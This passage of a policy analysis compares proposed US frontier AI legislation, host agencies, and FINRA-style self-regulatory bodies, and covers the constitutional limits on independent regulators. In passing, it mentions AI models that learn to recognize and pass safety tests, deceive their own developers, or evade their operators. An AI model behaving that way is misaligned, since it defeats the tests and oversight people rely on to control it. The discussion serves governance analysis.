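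Trahan lost her Republican partner, Obernolte, because of these changes, at least for now. She has said they are still talking, but he has not put his name to the new version, according to Hashim and colleagues.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls the proposal a floor that states can build on.

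| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, November | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Under secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | Senate-confirmed head in the Commerce Department | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary |
| Who tests models | Private evaluator that the developer hires | Private evaluator that the government assigns | Government staff inside the company |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | No | Yes |
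| Power to stop a model | Emergency orders only | Yes, plus corrective orders | Yes, both at release and in an emergency |
| Stronger state laws | Displaced on disclosure, audits and incidents | Preserved | Preserved |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current bills. It also deals more directly than any other bill with models that build their successors. CAISI would have permanent staff inside the companies and would test models before developers used them internally. It could also limit how fast a developer's models gained abilities, or how much computing power and other resources were used to build them, and could require a certain level of human oversight. They conclude that CAISI could in effect forbid AI research that runs without people.

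The plan would be demanding for CAISI, a small testing center. It would have to write binding standards, find a way to measure how quickly AI abilities are growing, and recruit enough experts to work inside every frontier developer. Embedded staff would learn more than visitors, since they would be there on ordinary days and could hear about problems before anyone wrote a report. They might also come to think like the engineers they worked beside. Moving them between companies would reduce that risk, but each company would then worry that they might reveal its secrets to competitors.

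Perhaps for these reasons, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the full system would start in September 2028. Until then, roughly as was the case last June, the government would have the power to stop a model but would lack most of the inspectors and standards it could use to decide when to do so.

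Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute review of her plan, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it replaced state laws with a single set of rules. None of the current House bills would do this, nor would the Senate's MONITOR Act. Cantwell's position matters more because Democrats take control of Congress in January, and she would be in line to chair the committee, which handles much technology legislation.

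Developers are drafting bills too. In October, Politico published one that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic had accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, so the disagreement is over how much power the law should give officials.

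### Which department?

All these federal bills would place AI oversight in the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISI. Its testers know the models, and it has agreements with the developers. Thomas accepts this choice somewhat reluctantly. He would split the center, leaving technical standards and international work at NIST and moving the testing of new models to a separate supervisor elsewhere in the department. NIST depends on companies' goodwill to develop voluntary standards, and it would be awkward for the same agency to both help companies and penalize them.

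In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the harshest action any US department had taken against an AI product, even though it traditionally promotes American industry and might be expected to go easy on developers. Its record so far suggests inconsistency more than leniency. A department whose secretary answers to the president can be too lenient with one company it favors and too severe with another, and its general attitude to business is little help in predicting which will happen.

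The president can now remove the heads of independent commissions too, so Thomas expects a regulator to follow the party in power wherever Congress puts it. He is probably right about its leaders, but the host agency still affects who works for the regulator, what information they can see and which part of the budget they compete for, as the Select Agent Program's experience suggests.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly favors having the SEC supervise an industry body. The SEC has long experience overseeing such bodies and demanding records from reluctant companies. However, Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise to judge cyber or biological tests and the security clearances and facilities to handle them. In the Madoff case, SEC examiners missed the fraud because they did not understand what they were examining. Thomas also rejects the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal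 Communications Commission, which he thinks are too politically controversial.

He dismisses the Energy Department, saying it has no regulatory culture and would see every question in terms of energy. That seems too harsh. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it employs scientists with clearances, owns some of the world's largest computers and has long experience protecting dangerous knowledge. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an evaluation program there, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that released advanced models without taking part. The laboratories would make good testers, but it is less clear whether the department could also write rules and defend them in court.

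Security agencies have the clearances and the intelligence about real attackers, and their role in AI oversight is growing. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the June executive order covers. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC, leads the White House task force that oversees the September accord with six companies. The accord has no penalties for a company that misses its deadlines (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). A bipartisan House bill would go further and let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face.

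Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a published test for biological weapons could help someone build one. But secrecy also hides mistakes. A company that fails a classified test may not learn why, its competitors cannot prepare for the same test, and outside scientists cannot point out that the test was bad. Developers also have information to protect, and Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's guide to the June order, advises them to get assurances that the government will protect it before they hand over a model.

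The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it has a use for a model that is very good at hacking. It may be excellent at judging how capable the model is but poor at judging whether the world would be safer without it. A security agency might also look mainly for spies and thieves, as the Select Agent Program's inspectors did, and overlook a model that deceives its own developer.

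### A separate body for each danger

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes dividing AI oversight among several existing agencies. Congress would charter private evaluation bodies, each specializing in one danger and answering to the agency that already deals with it. One for cyberattacks might report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. More than one body could compete in the same field, and the agency would compare how well they found problems.

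CAISI itself would decide which models are capable enough to need evaluation and set a minimum standard for all evaluators, because both decisions need to be uniform. It would also keep the agencies informed about what AI can do. The private bodies would test models and could issue provisional certificates, but a penalty, suspension or ban would have to come from a government agency or wait for its review.

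The proposal would assign oversight to agencies that already have the relevant expertise. A biologist at the health department can tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work in a laboratory, while a software tester at CAISI might need to ask a specialist. Specialized products would also avoid irrelevant tests, and if politicians weakened one agency, the others could continue their work.

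Cato acknowledges two of the risks, that developers would favor the most lenient evaluator and that evaluators would lower their standards to attract developers. A minimum standard helps only if CAISI can tell when someone has fallen below it, so CAISI would need to test models too, which would reduce the savings from dividing the work.

Dangers that no existing agency obviously covers are a harder problem. Cato lists loss of control among the risks of frontier models, but it gives examples of host agencies only for cyber and biological risks. No department has spent decades studying machines that evade their operators. Under Cato's plan, loss of control, the most novel danger, could go to CAISI by default or be left without a responsible agency.

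Splitting the tests among several bodies also produces more false alarms than using a single test. Suppose four bodies each test every model for a different danger, each wrongly flags 5% of safe models, and their mistakes are independent. A safe model would then have a 0.95⁴, or about 81%, chance of passing all four tests. Of 95 safe models, nearly 18 would fail at least one test, compared with about five under a single test with the same error rate. A single regulator running all four tests would produce as many false alarms, but it could consider the results together and decide which failures justified a delay. Under Cato's plan, the health department would have no reason to let a model through because it had done well on the hacking test.

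The safeguards can also conflict. Some of the harmless coding requests that Anthropic's new classifier refused may have come from people defending their own systems. CISA might want those requests answered while another agency wanted them refused. The White House would probably have to settle the disagreement, because Cato gives CAISI no authority over the other agencies' decisions.

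## How would an industry-funded self-regulatory body work?

The Cato Institute wants several small private evaluators instead of one large self-regulatory organization (SRO) because it expects the government to end up running a large one. Its evidence comes from American finance. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges write and enforce most of their own rules. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. Cato says the exchanges fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review their decisions and change their rules. FINRA, which took its present form in 2007, works under that tighter supervision. Most people who propose an SRO for AI want something close to FINRA.

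### How FINRA works

A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to join FINRA. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) points out that companies can choose which exchange lists their shares, but brokerages have no alternative to FINRA. A brokerage that loses its membership therefore loses its business. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Their brokers must pass its exams, and the firms pay fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. The fees support a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

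The board has twelve public governors and ten industry governors. Public governors must have no material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent association with one. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with seats reserved for small, medium and large firms, and the board fills the other seats. The SEC requires an independent majority but does not pick the governors.

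FINRA's staff draft rules on matters such as keeping records, supervising employees and treating customers fairly. For a major change, the SEC takes public comments and then decides whether to approve it, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. An AI body could use the faster procedure to replace a test that models had learned to recognize.

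FINRA examines every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. If examiners find a serious violation, enforcement staff can bring charges. Most firms settle. The rest go before a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Constitutional challenges may limit how quickly FINRA can expel a member.

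### FINRA's record

Industry money pays for a lot of inspection. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) inspects each US brokerage at least once every four years. Investment advisers have no SRO, and at the SEC's 2020 pace, an adviser could expect an inspection once every six or seven years.

Frequent inspection has not kept repeat offenders out of the industry. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used FINRA's public database to follow about 1.2 million brokers and other financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a regulatory penalty or a settlement with a customer, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after an offense, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, so about 70% of offenders were still in the industry a year later. Offenders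 who changed firms tended to join ones that already employed unusually many past offenders.

A settlement doesn't prove guilt, so the study probably counts some honest advisers as offenders. But the records did predict who would offend next, and FINRA had all of those records. *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars* (Tierney, 2024) used the same database and found that FINRA had concentrated its bars on cases of overt dishonesty and harm to investors. FINRA seems to remove the worst brokers while tolerating many other bad ones.

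Critics think FINRA treats firms just as gently. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) reports that FINRA labeled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year it had the power to apply that label to high-risk firms. SLCG, a consultancy that works for securities litigators, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA's 2021 fine of $57 million against the trading app Robinhood, its largest up to then, equaled about nine days of the company's revenue.

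An older scandal is more worrying for AI. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. By sticking to quarters, the dealers kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at their customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police these dealers, but outsiders spotted the pattern. The SEC then made the predecessor put more members of the public on its board, a lesson Thomas thinks a new SRO can apply from the start. But the dealers were suspected of collusion, and Thomas also wants an antitrust exemption so that AI developers can cooperate on safety. An agreement to delay new models could make the public safer, but it could also protect the developers' profits, and the supervising agency would have to tell which it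 was doing.

### Electricity and nuclear power

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the power grid. It began as a voluntary body after a blackout in 1965. In 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated NERC's voluntary policies. Two years later Congress authorized mandatory standards, supervised by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

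FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject but cannot write one itself. In April 2013 gunmen fired on an electrical substation in California and disabled 17 transformers. The following March, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for physical security. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard in November.

NERC has acted much more slowly without an order. After a freeze shut down power plants in Texas and the Southwest in 2011, a joint inquiry by FERC and NERC staff recommended better preparation for winter, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. Ten years later a worse freeze left millions of Texans without power, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards that August.

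The SEC's power is stronger because it can add to or delete from an SRO's rules. Thomas would give an AI supervisor both powers, so it could request a rule on a stated topic by a deadline and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. He expects developers to write good rules mainly because they would dislike the government's version more. NERC's delay over winter preparation suggests he is right to want a deadline.

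US power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant about every two years, watch the staff at work and grade the plant. The institute has no legal authority and doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others', and the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

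Nuclear companies are usually thought to regulate themselves because they expect a disaster at one plant to threaten all of them. In *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, Omarova (2011) argues that this shared danger made self-regulation possible in the nuclear and chemical industries, and that financial firms lack a comparable incentive. Even in nuclear power, peer pressure has needed support from a government regulator. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body, criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then pressed the company's board for a change of leadership, and the top executives left.

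AI developers share the nuclear industry's incentive to some extent, since a catastrophe caused by one might lead governments to shut down the others. But they compete more with each other. Most power companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing another company's engineers around. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things that would help OpenAI compete with it.

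*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that developers form a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards, organize peer review of incidents and pool safety research. Each developer would lose money when another had an accident, which would strengthen their incentive to prevent one another's accidents. But the pool could not hold enough to cover the worst accidents, so the incentive would be weakest for those.

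### The proposals of 2026

In April 2026, Thomas argued that competition was making AI developers less careful. A developer that spends longer on safety tests releases its model later and loses customers. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety commitment, saying it made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Compulsory membership in a self-regulatory organization (SRO) would hold every developer to the same rules. Congress would create a new supervising agency, which would recognize the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, as the SRO. Each member would pay fees and hold a board seat.

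Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a self-regulatory body called a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, under a department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy. Good tests for dangerous models do not exist yet, so FARO would begin by checking procedures. Each year, an outside auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer could respond to problems before the auditor finished the report, which would then go to FARO confidentially. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would declare to FARO that it had followed its framework.

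Google compares FARO to bodies that write binding rules, but *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), by Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits voluntary. So in its early years, FARO would add little to California's SB 53 beyond a confidential audit. Tests of the models themselves would come later.

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that developers start by voluntarily sharing models with a new standards body for up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for signs of deception, and it would update its tests about every three months. At first it would design them with the developers, but later it would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.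 Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Hassabis wanted it running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Hassabis's proposal, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has generally opposed licensing, but he also praised the proposal and preferred it to direct government regulation. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, objected that a voluntary system needs a precise plan for becoming mandatory. Hassabis gives no date or test for that change, so the developers under review could argue indefinitely that the process was not ready.

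Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, with the SEC as supervisor. According to the story, carried by Claims Journal, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan and Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg's sources could not say who would pay for the body or what tests it would run. The plan's most distinctive feature was that Wall Street would help set safety standards jointly with the AI industry. Banks are among the most likely victims of an AI model that can hack, which would give them a reason to insist on strict tests, but they have no special knowledge of biological weapons.

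Thomas published a revised design on July 30. He now proposed building the supervisor from CAISI rather than creating a new agency. Members would elect the industry's governors instead of each holding a seat, and funding would come from a levy on companies that supply computing power.

| | FARO (June) | Hassabis's standards body (July 14) | Thomas's SRO (July 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies that have developed a frontier model | Any developer whose model reaches set benchmark scores | US developers with a model above 10^26 training operations, plus others the supervisor designates |
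| Board | Independent and industry directors | Independent majority, with seats for technical experts and open-source developers | Independent majority; members elect the industry's governors |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Levy on computing providers |
| Review before release | Developer's declaration and voluntary audits at first, tests later | Voluntary at first, then compulsory | Compulsory, including for internal use |
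| Foreign models | Mutual recognition between governments | Same tests as US models | Cloud companies and resellers could offer only certified models |
| Openly downloadable models | No separate rule | Same tests as closed models | Supervisor keeps a register of models that companies may deploy |

Under Thomas's plan, a foreign developer would have to follow the rules without a vote on them. He thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules or see how well an American model can hack. Anyone who deployed an openly downloadable model would have to declare that they had not weakened its safeguards. He concedes that this requirement would control businesses much better than individuals, who can download a model and run it at home.

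The government's effort to set up a self-regulatory organization (SRO) stalled in August. The administration had circulated a draft executive order calling for one, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of later reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

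OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would write standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify auditors. 李 reported that the working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or who could join, and that it did not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in the first round of evaluations.

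*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies describe FINRA as their model, but that SAFA would have no government supervisor and nobody has explained how it would enforce anything. That makes it closer to the nuclear institute, but without the backing of a regulator like the NRC, which can close a plant, or an insurer that charges careless members more. SAFA would also lack the antitrust exemption that a statute could provide. As a temporary substitute, Thomas suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which can shield such agreements from antitrust claims. The government could then refuse to buy AI from companies that ignored the standards.

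### Who would control the board?

A public majority protects FINRA only if the public governors stay independent. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) describe a worry about "composition drift", in which public governors gradually acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift with them. They also compare industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis.

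Thomas had already responded to the concern about capture in April, arguing that companies influence AI policy through private lobbying anyway and that an SRO would at least give the public a formal part in the process. In July, he added that developers would want their rivals inspected. To protect the board from politicians, he would give governors staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. A committee with an independent majority would nominate each new independent governor, who would then need the support of most industry governors and most existing independent governors. The supervisor could veto the choice.

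The industry's vote on independent governors is a weakness in this design. Thomas wants governors whom developers respect, but if the industry held five seats, three of its governors could keep out anyone who had called for a halt to AI development. Over several years, the board might fill with independents the companies liked. Letting the supervisor choose from a shortlist would prevent this but would give politicians more influence.

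Conservative critics have the opposite worry, that an SRO answers to nobody. A 2025 Washington Examiner article called for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies, describing them as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". But the Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that the model might suit AI, because AI moves much faster than federal rulemaking.

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, would accept an SRO only as part of a wider system of public regulation. That seems wise given FINRA's record. The SEC can act when FINRA doesn't, and a supervisor of AI developers would need its own inspectors to notice that the SRO had failed.

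### Six firms instead of 3,000

Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, compared with the six companies that signed September's White House accord, and thinks its small size would help in some ways. It would be hard to overlook one of six AI developers, whereas a fraudster such as Bernard Madoff can hide among thousands of brokerages. An SRO could also keep examiners at every member all year instead of visiting every few years.

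Several of FINRA's other safeguards depend on having many members. Its strongest penalty, expulsion, is one of them. If FINRA expels a brokerage, customers can move to one of thousands of others. Expelling one of six AI developers could disrupt hospitals, banks and government departments that had built their systems around its models, so the developer might doubt that the SRO would ever do it. Smaller penalties, such as suspending one model or ordering more tests, would be more believable.

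FINRA's ten industry governors need the votes of two public governors to form a majority. On a smaller FINRA-style board with seven independent members and five from industry, the industry members would also need two outside votes. But the heads of six AI developers could easily agree on a common position, while small and large brokerages often want different things. If developers voted separately on each seat, any four of the six could also fill every industry seat. Congress could require cumulative voting, which lets a minority put all its votes behind one candidate.

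Discipline would be harder to keep fair than it is at FINRA, which can find panelists from firms that have no stake in a case. Any panelist from another AI developer would be judging a direct competitor, and their firm might gain customers from a harsh verdict. The panels would need retired engineers, academics or judges, who would need help understanding the newest systems.

FINRA can compare each firm with hundreds of similar ones to find those with unusually many complaints. A self-regulatory body for six AI developers could not tell from one bad year whether a company was careless or unlucky. It would have to examine each incident in detail and count near misses, which are more common than disasters.

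Funding looks like the easiest problem to solve. If the SRO needed $300 million a year and six members split the bill equally, each would pay $50 million, which Anthropic earned in less than seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. But each would supply a sixth of the budget, compared with about one three-thousandth for the average FINRA member, so the SRO would struggle if it lost any of them. A compulsory fee would stop a member from withholding its share in protest.

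Thomas prefers his levy on computing providers partly because it would dilute each developer's influence, but it would dilute it less than he suggests. Google is both a developer and one of the largest computing providers, and both Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic.

### Startups, spies and foreign governments

Thomas responds to the worry that certification would favor the largest developers by arguing that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of following the rules would not keep anyone out. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. Both replies address the cost of compliance, but a rule can favor incumbents without being expensive. For example, an SRO might require developers to be able to switch a model off, which Google could easily do with a model on its own servers but a company that publishes its weights could not. Such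 a rule might still be justified on safety grounds, so somebody outside the industry should decide whether to adopt it. For this reason, Thomas would leave the membership threshold and the rules for open models to the supervisor.

An AI SRO would also hold unusually dangerous information. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has produced a national security secret, but a body that tests every developer's unreleased models would soon produce them and become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Too much secrecy could turn it into an arm of the intelligence agencies.

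Under the proposal, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) would sort its findings from the start into public ratings, confidential reports for developers and classified details of dangerous abilities. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about real threats, but the government would not write the tests. The SRO could further reduce the risk from a break-in by testing models on the developers' own computers, so that a thief would find test results but no model weights in the SRO's systems. CAISI already faces much the same danger, so good security is needed under any model of regulation.

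Foreign governments may not trust an American body that American companies pay for. Google and Hassabis hope its standards will spread abroad, and Kahn notes that many countries already rely on the FDA's decisions about drugs. But the FDA is a government agency, and the European Union now has its own powers over frontier models. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. The allies might then want to see the classified results, which Congress would be reluctant to allow.

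They also think the American public would distrust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* similarly criticizes Google for helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Thomas would limit an SRO to catastrophic risks. A narrow task is easier to do well, provided other regulators deal with the rest.

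### Keeping industry money out of the standards

Nguyen and colleagues would split the work of a self-regulatory body into three parts and fund each differently. AI companies could not fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". They would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that develops AI benchmarks. Research institutes and civil rights groups would carry out the evaluations. Developers would sign multi-year agreements that tied their funding to model access, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

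Keeping industry money out of standard-setting protects the most important decision, because a developer that influences the standard can make every later test easier, while influencing one test result gets only one model approved. Standard-setting is also the part that could most easily do without industry money, since writing standards costs much less than testing models.

A neutral source of funding is hard to find. Congress could pay, but the standard-setters would then face the same political pressure as CAISI. Congress could reduce that pressure by paying several years in advance, which would make it harder for a president or a committee chairman to punish the standard-setters for a rule they disliked. Foundations have conflicts of interest too. Dustin Moskovitz, whose philanthropy is among the largest funders of AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic.

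## What does the US Constitution allow?

Congress can decide who pays for an AI regulator, but it has lost most of its power to stop a president from firing the regulator's leaders. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president may remove the heads of most federal agencies for any reason. That ruling matters most for a new agency or a division of an existing one. The Constitution also limits how much government power a private self-regulatory organization (SRO) can exercise, and any licensing system could face free-speech objections.

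### Who can fire the regulator

In 1914, Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law let the president remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a commissioner he disagreed with, without giving any of these reasons. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his pay.

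In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that President Roosevelt could not fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. Nine years earlier, it had held that a president could fire a postmaster at will because a postmaster helps carry out the laws. The justices distinguished the FTC from that case by describing its work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress relied on that distinction for 90 years to protect members of other commissions, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, from being fired without cause.

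In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with him and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone exercising it under him. He identified three of the FTC's powers as executive: writing rules that bind private parties, deciding cases against them in-house, and suing them in federal court. The same rule would probably apply to an AI regulator with any one of these powers.

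The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day. Trump had tried to fire one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she disputes. In *Trump v. Cook*, five justices let her stay in office while she challenges her removal and held that the president must give a governor notice and a chance to respond before removing them. They also upheld the law that protects governors from removal without cause. They reasoned that early Congresses had set up two national banks that ran largely free of presidential control, and that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes this as the only exception so far. It suggests that the Court might look for similar precedents from the founding era in future cases, but one would be hard to find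 for an AI regulator.

### What Congress can still do

Ten weeks after the ruling, Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House office that reviews regulations under President Obama, called for a new agency. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) outlines a body with five members and a chair. It could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It would have to weigh costs and benefits in writing rules, and might have to report to Congress or the public on the dangers of AI within 90 days. Sunstein was unsure whether it should license models or take its funding from AI companies.

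He would like the commission to be independent but thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress can make it so. The powers that would make the commission useful also make its members subject to removal. He suggests that the president could publicly promise to fire them only for cause. No court could enforce the promise, and the next president could ignore it, but breaking it would at least attract attention.

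Congress can still set fixed terms. Roberts pointed out that in 1789 James Madison proposed one for the Comptroller of the Treasury. The Comptroller would have needed the Senate's consent to stay on after each term, and the president could have removed him at any time. A fixed term therefore gives the Senate regular influence over who holds the job without protecting that person from removal.

Voting rules might do more. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to agree, before a commission acts. Suppose an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other party, and needed four votes for any decision, so that the president's party always needed at least one vote from the other side.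 If the president fired both members from the other party, as Trump did at the FTC, the commission could not decide anything until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

The effect of that paralysis on public safety would depend on whether developers needed a license to release a new model. No new model could come out if they did, but every one could if the commission had to issue an order to stop it. A voting rule meant to restrain a president who favored the industry could therefore help that president unless Congress also required approval before release.

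Separate funding gives a regulator little protection when the president can appoint someone who declines to collect it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve and does not depend on annual votes in Congress, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But in February 2025 its acting director, whom Trump had chosen, announced that the bureau would not take its next payment.

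Transparency rules look more promising. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies work. Congress could require an AI regulator to publish its test results by a deadline, with secrets removed, and to explain in writing any decision that went against its own testers' advice. It would then be unlawful for officials to pause such reports, as the White House reportedly told CAISI to do in June 2026.

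A second option is to separate testing from enforcement. The Court said Congress may still set up independent bodies to help it with its own functions, as long as they exercise no executive power. The Government Accountability Office, whose auditors exposed the weaknesses of the Select Agent Program, works for Congress, and the president cannot fire its head. A similar office could test frontier models and publish what it found. It would need the developers' agreement, or perhaps a congressional subpoena, to get access. It could not fine a developer or block a model, and it would depend on Congress as CAISI depends on the White House.

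The ruling may also affect lower-ranking officials. The Court did not decide whether the president can directly fire officials appointed by the head of a department, such as the under secretary in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees, according to the ABA Journal. If later cases go that far, a president who disliked a test result could fire the employees who ran the test as well as their boss.

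The president cannot fire state officials, such as California's attorney general or the people who will run New York's AI office. A state regulator can have strong powers and remain independent of the president, though not of its own governor or voters. Congress would remove that protection if it overrode the states' AI laws.

### How much power a private body can hold

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may exercise government power only if it is subordinate to a government agency that supervises it. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a law under which coal industry boards proposed prices to a federal commission, because the commission could approve, reject or change them.

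The main modern test has come from horseracing. In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve the authority's rules if they were consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's policy choices. In November 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held this arrangement unconstitutional.

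Within weeks, Congress changed the law to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, using words from the law that gives the SEC control over FINRA. All three appeals courts that have considered the question now accept the authority's rulemaking. An AI SRO could therefore probably write binding standards if its supervising agency could rewrite them.

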